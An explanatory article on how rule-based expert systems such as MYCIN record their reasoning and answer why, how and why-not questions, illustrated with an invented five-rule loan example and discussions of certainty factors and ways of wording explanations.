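# Explanation Facilities in Rule-Based Expert Systems: Checking Decisions and Training Staff

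## Rule-based expert systems and what their explanation facilities do

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialised field, such as medicine or lending, by applying many if-then rules. Experts in the field supply the rules, and each rule covers one small step of judgement by stating what to conclude when certain conditions hold. Because a person can read these steps, the program can include an explanation facility, which records them and displays them on request. A loan officer can use it to see why the system turned an application down, and a trainee can use it to learn how a more experienced colleague would have handled the same case.

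The idea took shape in MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team's own history, the project began as a more modest program to monitor physicians' antibiotic prescriptions and warn of unsuitable ones. That would have meant linking three Stanford computers, and the program would have needed an expert's knowledge of antibiotics in any case. So Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, and his colleagues built a consultant instead, which collected data by questioning the physician at a terminal. They first thought of storing the medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but infectious disease was too untidy a subject for that. They turned to rules, which were easier to understand for Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline,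 the two physicians supplying the knowledge, who could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. When the team applied for its first grant in October 1973, explanation was one of the three components it promised to build.

### The parts of the system

Most such systems have four main parts. The rule base holds all the rules. A separate store, often called working memory, holds the facts of the current case, both those the user has entered and those the rules have added. The inference engine chooses rules, tests their conditions against the stored facts and records their conclusions. The user interface carries questions, answers and advice between the system and the user.

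Rule-based expert systems differ from conventional programs in keeping the rules separate from the engine that applies them. Gevarter (1982) observed in *An Overview of Expert Systems*, a survey for the US space agency NASA, that conventional programs mix knowledge of the subject with instructions for using it. This makes them hard to change. The builders of an expert system can, at least ideally, add or remove rules without changing the engine.

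The same separation makes explanations easy to produce. MYCIN's developers stored each rule as data, so another part of the program could look up the rule that the engine executed, translate it into English and print it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical example: if an organism stains gram-positive, has the round shape of a coccus and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN had 200 rules of this sort in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Its advice and explanations were both based on its working memory, which Shortliffe calls the dynamic data base.

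### A worked example: five rules for a loan

A small lending system, invented for this text, shows the parts at work. Its rule base has five rules:

- R1: If debt payments exceed 0.40 of income, then debt burden is high.
- R2: If the applicant has been under 12 months in the job and has no guarantor, then income is insecure.
- R3: If debt burden is high and income is insecure, then refer the application to a senior officer.
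- R4: If debt burden is not high and there is no missed payment in 24 months, then approve.
- R5: If there are two or more missed payments in 24 months, then decline.

The applicant earns 3,000 a month and spends 1,350 of it on debt payments. She has been in her job for 8 months, has no guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot) and has missed no payments. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the rule "fires", and the engine adds its conclusion to working memory. The five rules give the following results for this applicant.

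| Rule | Test on this applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1,350 ÷ 3,000 = 0.45, which is above 0.40 | Fires: debt burden is high |
| R2 | 8 months in the job; no guarantor | Fires: income is insecure |
| R3 | Debt burden is high; income is insecure | Fires: refer to a senior officer |
| R4 | Debt burden is high | Fails |
| R5 | No missed payments; the rule needs two | Fails |

The system advises referring the case. R3 produces this advice, but it can fire only after R1 and R2 have each added a conclusion to working memory, so no single rule derives the advice from the applicant's raw figures alone.

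### Forward and backward chaining

An engine can link rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies every rule whose conditions they meet. For the loan applicant, the engine begins with all her details in working memory. R1 and R2 fire on those facts, and their conclusions meet R3's conditions, so R3 fires too. The engine stops when no further rule can fire.

R4 needs care because one of its conditions is a negative. If the engine tested R4 before R1, working memory would contain nothing about a high debt burden, and an engine that counted the missing entry as "not high" would approve the loan. The builder can prevent this by making the engine finish every rule that bears on debt burden before it tests R4, or by having it skip any rule whose conditions it cannot yet establish. MYCIN used the second method and ignored a rule if it could not determine whether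 a premise was true.

Backward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from a question and looking for rules that could settle it. Here the question is what to do with the application, and R3, R4 and R5 all apply to it. Suppose the engine takes R3 first. R3 depends on whether debt burden is high, which R1 can establish, so the engine turns to R1 and prompts the loan officer for the applicant's income and debt payments. R1 fires. R3 also depends on whether income is insecure, so the engine turns to R2 and prompts for the time in the job and then for a guarantor. R2 fires, and so does R3. If the applicant had been in the job for three years, R2 would have failed at its first condition and the engine would not have prompted for a guarantor.

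Some backward-chaining engines stop at the first answer, and such an engine would never look at this applicant's payment history. MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining but did not stop at the first answer. Its rules rarely gave certain conclusions, so it tried every rule relevant to a hypothesis and combined the results. An engine that handled the loan this way would drop R4 immediately, because working memory already shows a high debt burden, and would then ask the officer about missed payments to test R5.

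The choice of direction depends on how the facts arrive. Forward chaining suits a lender who already has a completed form, while backward chaining suits a conversation, because each question to the user has a purpose and many questions never need to be asked. Both can require a lot of computation in a large rule base. Gevarter objects that unguided forward chaining derives everything derivable, whether or not anyone needs it. Backward chaining has difficulty when the conditions of rules interact, because the engine has to find one set of values that meets them all, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly. Five loan rules are too few to cause either problem.

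### Certainty factors

The loan rules are all-or-nothing, but medical rules seldom are. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team's account of how it dealt with this problem, reports that Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they described their reasoning to the team. The team's solution was the certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that MYCIN attached to a conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it. A factor of +1 means that the conclusion is definitely true, and −1 means that the evidence has ruled it out. In Shortliffe's examples, 0.8 means strongly suggestive evidence and 0.3 means weakly suggestive evidence. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against balances out.

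Rules carry certainty factors as well. When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN multiplied the lowest of their certainty factors by the rule's own factor. In one of Shortliffe's examples, working memory holds factors of 1.0 that an organism is gram-negative, 0.8 that it is rod-shaped and 0.6 that it is aerobic. A rule with a factor of 0.8 concludes from these three features that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The conclusion gets a factor of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

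Often two rules support the same conclusion. If their separate contributions are x and y, both positive, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x).

The first piece of evidence leaves a gap of 1 − x short of certainty, and the second closes a fraction y of that gap. Suppose the lender split R2 into two weaker rules for insecure income, one based on a short time in the job, with a factor of 0.4, and the other on the lack of a guarantor, with a factor of 0.3. Both fire for the applicant, and together they give 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58. The opposite order gives 0.3 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3), which is also 0.58. MYCIN treated a condition as met only when its factor was above 0.2, so 0.58 would be enough for R3 to fire.

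Conflicting evidence caused more difficulty. At first MYCIN combined the supporting evidence into one figure and the opposing evidence into another, then subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules of moderate strength could bring a conclusion to about 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just under the threshold. From about 1977 the program used a formula by Bill van Melle, a member of the team, which divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two figures. With this formula, the same evidence gives about 0.99.

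The 0.58 is a certainty factor, which measures how much a piece of evidence changes someone's belief, as Heckerman (2016) explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. It is not a 58 per cent chance, because it does not take into account how likely the conclusion was beforehand. Heckerman also shows that the formula for combining certainty factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. In his example, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands dead at Chernobyl should count for much less once one learns that all three came from the same telephone interview, but the formula gives the same total either way. The lender's system would make the same mistake with a payslip and an employer's letter that both rely on one payroll entry. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend replacing the factors with belief networks, which are diagrams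 of which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. Their recommendation carries some weight because Shortliffe helped invent the certainty factor.

In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, both working with the MYCIN group, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor in the rules to a coarser scale. When the only values allowed were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in three cases and its recommended treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. So the exact numbers did not much affect MYCIN's results, though ten cases is a small test, and treatment is not a sensitive measure because one drug often covers several organisms. A person who sees 0.58 beside a conclusion can take it as a rough grade of support and ignore the second decimal.

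### What an explanation is for, and what kinds there are

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a programmer's tool. To help him find faults, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in program code, the rule the system was working on. According to the team's retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team concluded in its weekly research meetings that the same rule in English would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. The team later developed much fuller commands for asking why and how, and eventually identified five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Southwick's review of the field, *Explaining reasoning* (1991), gives a similar list of four.

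Explanations serve four purposes for someone running a system like the loan desk. Builders use them to debug, tracing a wrong answer back to the rule that produced it, such as an R1 in which somebody typed 0.04 instead of 0.40. People who must act on a recommendation use them to check whether the rules and facts behind it fit the case, as physicians have to when they carry the legal and moral responsibility for a treatment. Explanations can also persuade users who did not expect the answer by showing them the grounds for it. Finally, they teach users the rules by showing them applied to real cases. One person may want different things on different days, and Gevarter quotes the British researcher Donald Michie's division of users into clients, who want answers; tutors, who improve the system's knowledge; and pupils, who learn from it.

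Explanations also differ in what they contain. A trace explanation shows the rules and facts that led to a conclusion, for instance that the case goes to a senior officer under R3 because R1 applied to debt payments at 0.45 of income and R2 applied to 8 months in the job with no guarantor. A justification gives the reason a rule is sound, for instance that a borrower who already spends more than two-fifths of her income on debt has little left over if something goes wrong. A strategic explanation describes the overall plan and the order of work, for instance that the system checks whether the applicant can afford the loan before it checks her payment record. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, add descriptions of the system's terminology, which a loan officer would need if it was unclear whether "debt payments" include rent.

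Southwick points out that these kinds of explanation require different work from the builder. A trace needs only the rules and the record of the case, which the system already has. R1 to R5 do not include the reason for the 0.40 limit or for taking up R3 before R5, so a lender who wants the system to explain these has to write down the reasons and the plan separately.

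## Recording a consultation and answering why, how and why not

Randall Davis, who wrote MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands as part of his work on the TEIRESIAS program, describes how to build a trace explanation in *Explanation* (1980). The builder first chooses the smallest event worth explaining, which for MYCIN was one attempt to apply one rule. The builder then alters the inference engine to record every such event, chooses a framework in which users can make sense of the events, and writes a program that uses the record and the framework to answer questions. In a backward-chaining system, the tree of goals and subgoals that the engine works through already provides the framework.

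Recorded events can be too large or too small to explain a decision. A chess program that reported only that it had picked the best move would explain nothing, and one that listed its operations on the processor's registers would give too much detail to follow. Single rules were a suitable size for MYCIN because physicians had supplied them and each covered about one step of a medical argument. Davis warns that, with the methods of the time, builders could not add an explanation facility to a finished system and had to plan for it when they chose how the system would reason.

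### The history tree

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call MYCIN's record the history tree. Each node stands for one goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. It holds the number of any question MYCIN asked the physician about that goal, the rules the engine tried, whether each succeeded and, if not, which clause (condition) failed. When a clause depended on something not yet known, the engine set up a new goal and placed its node below the rule that needed it.

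Suppose such an engine handles the loan applicant from the five-rule example. The tree holds eight goals by the end of the consultation.

| Goal | Rule that called for it | What the engine did |
|---|---|---|
| A. What to do with the application | None (starting goal) | R3 succeeded: refer. R4 failed at its first clause. R5 failed at its only clause |
| B. Is debt burden high? | R3 | R1 succeeded: 0.45 against a limit of 0.40 |
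| C. Monthly income | R1 | Question 1: 3,000 |
| D. Monthly debt payments | R1 | Question 2: 1,350 |
| E. Is income insecure? | R3 | R2 succeeded |
| F. Months in the job | R2 | Question 3: 8 |
| G. Guarantor | R2 | Question 4: none |
| H. Missed payments | R5 | Question 5: none |

The entry for R1 includes the two numbers that the engine compared, because an officer who saw only "R1 succeeded" would have to recalculate them. A lender that expects to change its rules should also store the wording of each rule. Otherwise a query six months later may show a limit that did not apply on the day of the consultation.

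### Why the system wants a fact

The officer has reached question 3, the applicant's time in the job, and types WHY. The program goes up from goal F to the rule that called for it, R2, and then to the goal that R2 could settle, E. It prints that the answer will help to determine whether income is insecure, because income is insecure if the applicant has been under 12 months in the job and has no guarantor. If the officer types WHY again, the program takes the same step up from E to R3 and goal A. It prints that debt burden is already known to be high, so if income is insecure too, the case goes to a senior officer. If the officer types WHY once more, the program finds nothing above A.

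According to Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN translated "why" internally as asking which rule the current goal appears in and what goal that rule concludes about. A person who types "why" could mean several other things, so MYCIN printed its interpretation of the question before the answer.

A system can answer WHY without the whole tree. Amzi's *Explanation*, a programming tutorial with working Prolog code, does this with one extra argument, a list of rule numbers. Whenever the engine starts a rule, it adds the rule's number to the front of the list and passes the list to any goals the rule sets up. When the engine reaches a question for the user, the list contains the chain of rules that led to that question. If the user types "why" instead of answering, the program prints the chain and repeats the question.

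Scott and colleagues print a dialogue that shows the commands used on a real rule base. At question 15, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection with the first organism in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 037. The display lists as already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under this rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The rule also gives weak evidence (0.1) for a different organism, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which MYCIN prints last because it is not relevant to the current goal.

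When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up the tree to Rule 003, which uses the organism's category to work out its identity, with a certainty factor of 0.9. The physician then moves down the tree by typing HOW with the number of the line about oxygen. MYCIN shows that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN shows that the physician supplied it at question 11.

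Climbing one rule at a time gets tedious in a long chain, particularly when some of the rules are only definitions. Davis let the user type a number after WHY to set the size of the step. TEIRESIAS measured the distance between two goals as −log of the certainty factor of the rule that joined them, so a definitional rule, with a factor of 1.0, had length zero, and rules with lower factors were longer. The program scaled the whole distance to the top of the tree to 10, so "WHY 4" covered about two-fifths of it, which was three rules in Davis's example. If the answer was too compressed, the command EXPLAIN went through the same part of the chain in smaller steps.

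Davis admits that the measure has no formal basis, since certainty factors are not probabilities, and that it does not account for what the user already knows. It would also fail on the five loan rules, which are all certain, so every step would have length zero.

Some questions do not come from a rule. MYCIN's first eight or nine came from a start-up routine that gathered standard facts in the order physicians were used to giving them. Davis ranked accuracy above ease of understanding, so he did not invent a rule to explain these questions. TEIRESIAS replied that the fact was one of the standard ones for a culture or an organism, then searched the rule base and graded the fact's importance by the number of rules that used it. A loan system that begins with a fixed form would need the same kind of answer for every box on it.

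### How it reached a conclusion

HOW traces a conclusion down the tree. The program finds the goal that the conclusion settles, lists the rules that concluded it, and shows each rule's clauses. The user can then ask HOW about any clause, and so on down to facts that somebody typed in. For the referral, HOW gives R3 with its two clauses, high debt burden and insecure income. HOW on debt burden gives R1 and the comparison of 0.45 with 0.40. HOW on the income figure gives question 1 as its source.

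An expert system can either store the derivation of a conclusion or work it out again on request, and Amzi's tutorial includes one system of each kind. One attaches to each fact a list of the rules that directly concluded it. The other stores no derivation and proves the conclusion again when the user types "how". Proving it again is easier to program, but the new proof matches the original only if nobody has changed the rules or facts in between. Storing the derivation is therefore safer for a lender who may have to defend a decision later.

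The builder also has to choose whether each answer should print rule numbers, the rules directly behind the conclusion, or the entire tree beneath it. MYCIN printed one level and let the user ask for more.

Telling users only that they supplied a fact can puzzle them if the system has reworded their answer without telling them. For example, a physician who entered "blood" as the site of a culture might later see a rule about normally sterile sites and ask how MYCIN had determined that the site was one of them. TEIRESIAS replied that the physician had supplied the fact and listed the normally sterile sites, including blood.

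A physician could also ask HOW about a goal that the engine had not yet settled. TEIRESIAS then listed the rules already used, the rule in progress and those that might still help. It left out rules that the patient's data had already excluded, so that the physician did not pursue them.

### Why it did not reach a different one

An officer who expected an approval will want to know why the loan was not approved. The program starts with the rule base, because the history tree alone cannot list everything that might have happened. It retrieves every rule that could have produced the expected conclusion, looks each one up in the tree, and reports the clause that failed. Only R4 approves loans, and it failed at its first clause because the debt burden is high. The officer can then use HOW to see why the program rated the debt burden as high.

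Scott and colleagues describe a medical case in which a physician asks MYCIN why it ruled out streptococcus. One rule, Rule 033, could have concluded that the organism was streptococcus, but its second clause requires a round organism. MYCIN had already recorded that clause as false, so the engine never tried the rule. When the physician then asks why the organism is not round, MYCIN replies that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

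A rule can also go unused without any of its clauses being false. Sometimes MYCIN never took up the goal that the rule served. In one sample, it had not looked for a blood count because the count mattered only to a rule about contamination, and nothing in the case had raised the issue of contamination. Rule 112 went unused because it would have made the reasoning circular. The organism's identity depended on an earlier organism, which depended on oxygen requirements, which depended on category, which under Rule 112 depended on identity. The engine has to record these reasons when they arise, since a plain "not used" would leave the physician to guess which one applied.

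Certainty factors rate a clause on a scale rather than as true or false, so an explanation needs a cutoff. *Explanation*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page on EMYCIN (MYCIN's engine without the medical rules), uses 0.2. A "why" answer reports the rules whose premises scored above 0.2, and a "why not" answer reports the first clause that scored below it. It would be sensible to print the value too, to distinguish a clause that narrowly missed at 0.19 from one at −0.9.

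Reporting only the first failed clause can mislead. If an applicant's debt payments are too high and she has also missed two payments, the facility would report only the debt burden. She might then pay off a card and apply again, only to be declined under R5 for the missed payments. Testing the remaining clauses avoids this, although in a backward-chaining system it may require asking the user for facts the engine did not otherwise need.

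### What would change the advice

Scott and colleagues list five types of question that MYCIN could answer about a consultation. The list omits the question an applicant is most likely to have, which is what it would take to be approved. A program can answer this by searching for changes to the facts that would lead to approval.

1. Take the rules that could give the wanted advice, and find their failed clauses.
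2. Follow each failed clause down the tree to the facts that the user entered.
3. Work out the nearest value of each fact that would make the clause true.
4. Put the new value into the case and run the whole rule base again.

Only R4 can approve the loan, and it failed because it requires that the debt burden not be high. R1 classifies the debt burden as high when payments exceed 0.40 of income. To stop R1 from firing, payments have to fall to 1,200, which is exactly 0.40 of the 3,000 income, or income has to rise to 3,375. In the second run, with payments of 1,200, R1 fails. R2 still fires because the applicant's job and lack of a guarantor have not changed, but R3 fails without a high debt burden, and R4 approves the loan.

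The second run is necessary because one fact can feed several rules. A search designed only to remove the referral might propose a guarantor, which would stop R2, and therefore R3, from firing. But R4 would still fail on debt burden, so the five rules would give no advice, which is a gap in the rule base.

The search grows quickly with the number of facts. Five facts allow five single changes and ten pairs. Forty yes-or-no facts allow 40 single changes, 780 pairs and more than a trillion combinations in all, so a practical program stops after one or two changes. The stored derivations help to narrow the search. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* shows that a program which records the justification for each of its beliefs can pinpoint the assumptions beneath any one of them. Temple University's course notes, *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, likewise explain that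 the justification indicates which assumptions to change. Here the derivation of "debt burden is high" includes only income and payments, so the program can ignore the other three facts. The builder still has to mark which facts a person can alter, because an applicant can pay off a debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

### During the consultation and after it

MYCIN divided these jobs between two programs. The reasoning status checker ran during the consultation and accepted few commands beyond WHY and HOW. It could be simple because the user was asking about the question MYCIN had just asked. The general question answerer ran during or after the consultation and accepted questions typed in English about the case or the rule base in general.

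Scott and colleagues describe the question answerer's command of English as crude. The program reduced each word to a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to decide the type of question. A separate routine for each type looked up the answer and filled in a template. A question about when MYCIN decides that an organism is a contaminant produced a list of ten rules, any of which the physician could ask to see. This method was good enough because the vocabulary of infectious disease is small and technical.

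However, it did not keep track of the conversation, so every question about a case had to name the organism or culture in full. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* distinguishes feedforward from feedback explanation, terms that later researchers adopted. Feedforward explanation tells users why a fact is needed while they are entering data, and feedback explanation tells them afterwards how the system reached its conclusion. A loan desk could offer the first through a WHY button beside each box on the form, and the second through HOW and WHY NOT buttons beside the advice.

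### When the engine chains forward

A forward-chaining engine starts from the completed form, so it has no tree of goals and usually no question for the user to query. Instead, it stores each new fact with pointers to the rule that produced it and the facts that rule used. Stallman and Sussman did this for electrical circuits in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*. In the loan case, "refer" points to R3 and to the two facts about debt burden and income. These facts point in turn to R1 and R2 and to the form. HOW follows the pointers as it followed the tree.

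Answering WHY NOT takes more work because the engine may not record rules that did not fire. The program has to test R4 afterwards against the facts in working memory, and it finds the same failed clause.

With a large rule base, the bigger problem is that the trace is too long to read, even in good English. XSEL helped salespeople at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation put together orders for VAX computers. Kukich, in *Explanation Structures in XSEL*, counts more than 3,000 rules. Between 500 and 5,000 rules might fire while XSEL gathered the customer's requirements, mostly by backward chaining, and about 3,000 more while it chose the components by forward chaining.

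Kukich had the rules leave links between facts as they fired, and built the explanation from the links. Some links record only that one fact depended on another, while others name the relation, such as a sum or a component that satisfies a requirement. When a salesperson asked why the order included four disks of one model, the program answered briefly that the customer required 900 megabytes of removable storage, each disk holds 205, and the order had to cover at least 90 per cent of the requirement. Four disks give 820 megabytes, just over the 810 needed, and three would have given 615. The commands "explain more" and "explain less" changed how many levels the program printed.

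The gain required about 500 additional rules for the explanation program, and the reasoning rules had to record the links.

### Explaining combined evidence

In the loan example, one rule settles each goal. When several uncertain rules contribute to a conclusion, listing them does not show how much each one mattered. Scott and colleagues print MYCIN's explanation of how it identified an organism as *E. coli*. It shows 0.47 beside Rule 021, 0.55 beside Rule 084 and 0.74 beside Rule 003, along with a factor of 0.3 that the physician entered at question 9.

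These figures are running totals, so 0.74 is not the strength of Rule 003. Working MYCIN's formula backward from the physician's 0.3 gives contributions of about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42 for the three rules. Trying the rules in a different order would have changed the running totals but not the final 0.74. The explanation would be easier to read if it showed the separate contributions.

When rules give evidence both for and against a conclusion, a reader who wants to know where the final number came from needs the formula that combined them as well as the rules. In one of Davis's examples, Rule 027 gives 0.8 that an organism is facultative, and Rule 033 gives 0.2 that it is not. TEIRESIAS displayed both rules and then the result, 0.6, which is the first number minus the second. MYCIN used this method at first, but the formula that replaced it gives (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The two rules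 on the screen would look the same under either method.

Dempster-Shafer theory, another way of handling uncertainty, makes tracing harder still. It lets a piece of evidence support a group of hypotheses without dividing that support among the members, and it gives each hypothesis an interval instead of a single number. The lower end is the support the evidence commits to the hypothesis, and the upper end is one minus the support against it. *Implementing Evidential Reasoning in Expert Systems* (Yen, 2013) describes GERTIS, a 1980s prototype that used the theory to choose among 19 diagnoses of joint disease. Because the diagnoses exclude one another, almost any rule about one of them shifts the intervals of the rest, so a full trace for a single diagnosis would list many rules that seem unrelated to it.

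Yen's remedy was to give each rule a "role", which names the diagnosis the rule is really about and the kind of effect it has. For example, if a blood test called latex agglutination is negative, one rule concludes with certainty 1.0 that the patient either has the seronegative form of rheumatoid arthritis or does not have rheumatoid arthritis at all. Its role is simply to support the seronegative form. GERTIS used roles only for explanations, not for the calculation. It also stored which diagnoses were subtypes of others, so it could explain the seronegative form partly by the evidence for rheumatoid arthritis in general and offer to explain that next.

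In the sample session, the diagnosis gets the interval 0.423 to 1.000, and the explanation cites one rule and the parent disease. The session shows a rule giving 0.560 for rheumatoid arthritis, but not the arithmetic that connects this figure to the interval's lower bound of 0.423. The roles also depend on the person who writes the rules, and a wrong role would produce a tidy explanation that hid the real source of the belief.

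Probabilities pose a similar problem. Davis doubted that a program using Bayes' theorem could give a physician any useful account of itself in the middle of a calculation, because physicians do not reason by such steps. Norton (2013), in *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems*, also describing work from the 1980s, gave up on retelling the calculation and looked for the event that had done most to change the answer. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the measure is

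Effect = [P(H and E) − P(H)P(E)] × [P′(H) − P(H)] × [P′(E) − P(E)],

where P is a probability before the new information and P′ is the probability after it. The first bracket is positive if H and E tend to occur together. The other two are the amounts by which each has changed. The program computes the effect for every candidate E and names the one with the largest value.

Norton's example is a network about whether a driver gets a ticket after an accident. Learning that the driver had nothing to drink lowers the probability of impairment from 0.05 to 0.01 and the probability of a ticket from 0.09 to 0.06. Impairment raises the probability of a ticket by 0.70, so the first bracket is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. Multiplying this by the changes in the ticket and impairment probabilities gives an effect of 0.035 × (−0.03) × (−0.04) = 0.000042. The number is useful only for ranking causes against each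 other. The user instead reads that a ticket became less likely because impairment became less likely.

Because the measure is symmetrical, it cannot distinguish causes from effects. The program could therefore report that a faulty car had become more likely because a ticket had become more likely. To prevent this, Norton let the builder draw in which events cause which, and restricted explanations to causes. Neither Norton nor Yen tested the explanations on users.

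### Questions that a trace cannot answer

A physician might want to know why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids. Clancey explains that the engine tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. Alcoholism came first only because Rule 535 mentions it and Rule 543 mentions steroids. Within a rule, the experts sometimes chose the order of the clauses deliberately so that one question would come before another. They did not record their reasons, though, and someone reading the trace cannot tell a deliberate order from an accidental one.

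The trace also does not show why a rule is true. Davis gives the example of a rule that links certain infections caught in hospital with *Pseudomonas*. A student might well wonder why the rule holds. Such bacteria are common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no record of that fact. Amzi's tutorial gives an everyday example, a system for car trouble that advises the driver to wait five minutes and try again. It explains this advice by repeating the rule's conditions, which are that the engine turns over, the car does not start, and there is a smell of petrol. Neither the rule nor the explanation mentions a flooded engine.

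The trace does not record steps that the system carries out outside its rules. MYCIN chose its final combination of drugs largely through ordinary program code, which tried to cover all the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects. WHY and HOW could not explain what that code did, although the choice of drugs was the advice the physician wanted. Similarly, if a lender calculated affordability in a spreadsheet and passed only the result to the rules, the trace would show the figure and the rule that used it, but not how the figure was calculated.

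## Attaching explanations to rules and objects and putting them into words

A trace shows which rules fired and on what facts, but "R2 succeeded" is of little use to a loan officer, so somebody has to put the explanation into words. This is easy because rule bases are modular, with each rule a separate unit that has its own conditions and conclusion. A builder can write a sentence about R2 without reading R1 or R3, store it under R2's number, and have the explanation facility print it whenever R2 fires. In a conventional program, the same test might sit in the middle of a long calculation, with no obvious place for the sentence.

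Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, suggest treating each rule as an object with a record that holds an English version of the rule, the name of the person who supplied it, the date of its last change, the cases it is based on, and the wording of any question for the user. They also advise builders to collect rules in the form "if, then, because" from the first interviews, since early sessions with experts tend to produce better explanations than problem-solving rules. They add that a definitional rule, with a certainty factor of 1.0, needs less explanation than a judgement.

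### One rule worded four ways

Builders have four main ways to put explanations into words. The table shows R2 in each form for the loan applicant, who has been in her job for 8 months and has no guarantor. The rule and the wordings are made-up examples.

| Method | What the officer reads | What the builder supplies | If the lender raises the limit from 12 months to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The applicant has been in the job for less than a year and has no guarantor, so her income is insecure. | A passage for every rule | The text stays the same until somebody edits it |
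| Template | IF 1) the time in job of the applicant is less than 12 months, and 2) the guarantor of the applicant is none, THEN the income of the applicant is insecure. | A pattern for every building block of the rule language | The number changes automatically |
| Generated text | Her income counts as insecure because she has been in the job for 8 months, 4 short of the 12 that the lender expects from someone without a guarantor. | A model of the subject and a program that composes sentences | The number changes automatically |
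| Language model | Her income is not yet secure because she started her job only eight months ago. | A prompt containing the rule and the case | The number changes if the prompt contains the new rule |

The language model's sentence is the easiest to read, but it doesn't mention that finding a guarantor would also have stopped R2 from firing.

### Fixed text and the fidelity requirement

Fixed text, often called canned text, is written in advance by a person. Tong, who built an explanation facility for a grammar-writing system, stored such text in special files that described the grammar rules and variables. The writer can make the text as clear as they like and adapt the wording to the reader.

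The text attached to a rule can become false when the rule changes. If the lender raises R2's limit to 18 months and nobody edits the text, an applicant with 15 months in the job and no guarantor will correctly trigger R2, but the officer will read that the applicant has been in the job for less than a year. The program still runs normally, so the mistake can last until somebody happens to compare the sentence with the form.

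In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list fidelity as the first requirement. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, or people have no grounds for trusting it. Moore and Paris conclude that a facility must compose its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They rule out fixed text and prewritten templates because nobody can guarantee that the text will still match the program as the system evolves.

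The argument is hard to answer when applied to fixed text. A lender could reduce the risk by storing a date with each rule and each passage, as the records of Fennel and Johannes would allow, and flagging any passage older than its rule. That would catch outdated text, but not text that was wrong from the start. For templates, the strength of the argument depends on what the template describes.

### MYCIN's templates

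The MYCIN team built its rules from a library of 60 primitives, small functions that each do one thing. SAME tests whether a property has a certain value, and CONCLUDE adds a conclusion to working memory. Scott and colleagues give Rule 009 as an example. In code, the rule's premise uses SAME twice, to compare the organism's gram stain with GRAMNEG and its shape with COCCUS. The action uses CONCLUDE with the property IDENTITY, the value NEISSERIA and the number 800, which stands for a certainty factor of 0.8.

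Every primitive has a template with blanks, which the translator fills with English names for whatever the rule contains. It translates the first condition as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg" and the action as strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is *Neisseria*. The team therefore had to describe 60 primitives instead of almost 500 rules. A new rule needed no description if its author built it from existing primitives.

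The templates also let the program search the rules. The template for CONCLUDE marks its third blank as the value concluded. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, the program takes the list of rules about identity and keeps those with NEISSERIA in that blank. The program needs this kind of search to answer a WHY NOT question.

MYCIN generates the wording of its explanations from the rules that the engine executes, so a change to a rule appears in its explanation at once. Moore and Paris's objection therefore applies mainly to templates written for individual rules. A smaller gap remains, because the printed rules don't show everything the primitives do. For example, the word "is" leaves out MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2 for accepting a condition, so raising the cutoff to 0.5 would not have changed the printed rules.

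Templates also produce awkward prose that is the same for every reader. A specialist and a new trainee would both see "gramneg", and neither could ask the program to rephrase it.

### Generated text

A text generator determines the content, order and wording of a text. Moore and Paris's system used a record of what the user already knew to tailor each answer, so it added a definition when it had to use an unfamiliar term.

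Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that few developers adopted this kind of framework. Developers had to write an abstract description of their knowledge, from which the framework compiled the rules, and those who mainly wanted the system to give correct advice saw this as a burden. Barzilay and colleagues instead left the rules unchanged and gave the explanation work to a second person, the communication engineer.

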